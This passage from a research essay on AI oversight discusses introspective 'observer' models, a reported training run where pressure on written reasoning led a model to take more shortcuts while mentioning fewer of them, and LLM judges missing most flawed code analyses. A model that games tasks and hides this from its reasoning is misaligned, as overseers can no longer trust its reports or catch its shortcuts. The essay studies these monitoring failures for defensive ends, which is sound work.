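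This still doesn't show that the observer can examine its own activations. A copy of the assistant can easily predict what the assistant would have answered without the user's opinion by answering the question itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* acknowledges that the observer may simply have learned to predict the assistant's behaviour. The earlier findings it reviews are also mixed. Binder and colleagues (2024) found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do, but Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) found that this advantage does not always appear after training.

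If the observer's verdict is right, how it reached that verdict may not matter for oversight, but it would matter if conditions changed. An observer that predicts the assistant's actions from its usual behaviour could miss an unprecedented act, while one that reads the activations behind the act might catch it.

### Training pressure on written reasoning

Privileged access is useful only if the model reports what it has access to, and training can change whether it does. In October 2026, Google reported on a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google analysed the run to estimate the effect of this kind of training.

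Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the pressure on its reasoning was probably the cause.

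Shortcuts themselves seem to have become more common, because features of the solutions that usually indicate one rose by 26%. If shortcuts rose by the same amount, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model took silently would have grown from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% fall in vocabulary would then mostly reflect less explicit wording. Anyone monitoring the run by counting those words would have concluded that the model was becoming much more honest in its work, when it seems to have been taking more shortcuts.

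At the end of training, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts in its reasoning, so the reasoning was still of some use to a monitor. But the run was small, and with longer training under the same pressure, the model might mention a smaller share of them.

### Shared faults and shared motives

The same pressure could affect a confession or an observer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises against training the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer. People can use the reports to investigate an incident or decide which outputs to review, but if they also use them to correct the model's behaviour, they may lose the ability to detect that behaviour.

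The two roles are hard to keep apart because they share a network. Training the observer changed the assistant, even though the researchers tried to prevent this. The assistant became much more accurate when answering follow-up questions about its own conduct, with mean AUROC rising from 0.776 to 0.892. It also became slightly easier for GLM-5.3 to monitor (0.848, up from 0.828). These effects are welcome, but they make it plausible that training the assistant could also change the observer. If training gave the assistant a reason to deceive people, the observer might acquire the same tendency. The researchers didn't test models with hidden aims, so the results provide little evidence about this case.

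The observer also shares the assistant's mistaken beliefs. The test of lying under pressure accounts for this by comparing each answer with what the assistant says under neutral conditions, not with the correct answer. An assistant that always gives the same wrong answer therefore counts as honest. This is a reasonable way to define lying, but an observer can score perfectly on the test and still approve harmful actions that the model wrongly believes are harmless.

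An outside monitor doesn't share the assistant's motives, but it has its own weaknesses. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three OpenAI models judge other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The judges had the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer, but they labelled only four of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one incorrect analysis that all three judges accepted, the model claimed that hidden null characters would make a program write past the end of its memory. The functions involved all stop at the first null character, so the overflow can't happen that way. A human expert with the same information agreed with the original human labels much more often than the judges did, so the judges had enough information but didn't use it well.

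Li and colleagues also tried a stricter rubric that required the judges to quote code as evidence, and the judges then accepted almost nothing. Outside monitors can therefore fail even when they have the whole transcript and an answer key. An observer can fail because it has the same beliefs or aims as the assistant. Using both would help to the extent that they miss different cases. Researchers could test this by training an assistant to pursue a known hidden aim, then counting the harmful acts that the observer misses, that an outside monitor misses, and that both miss.
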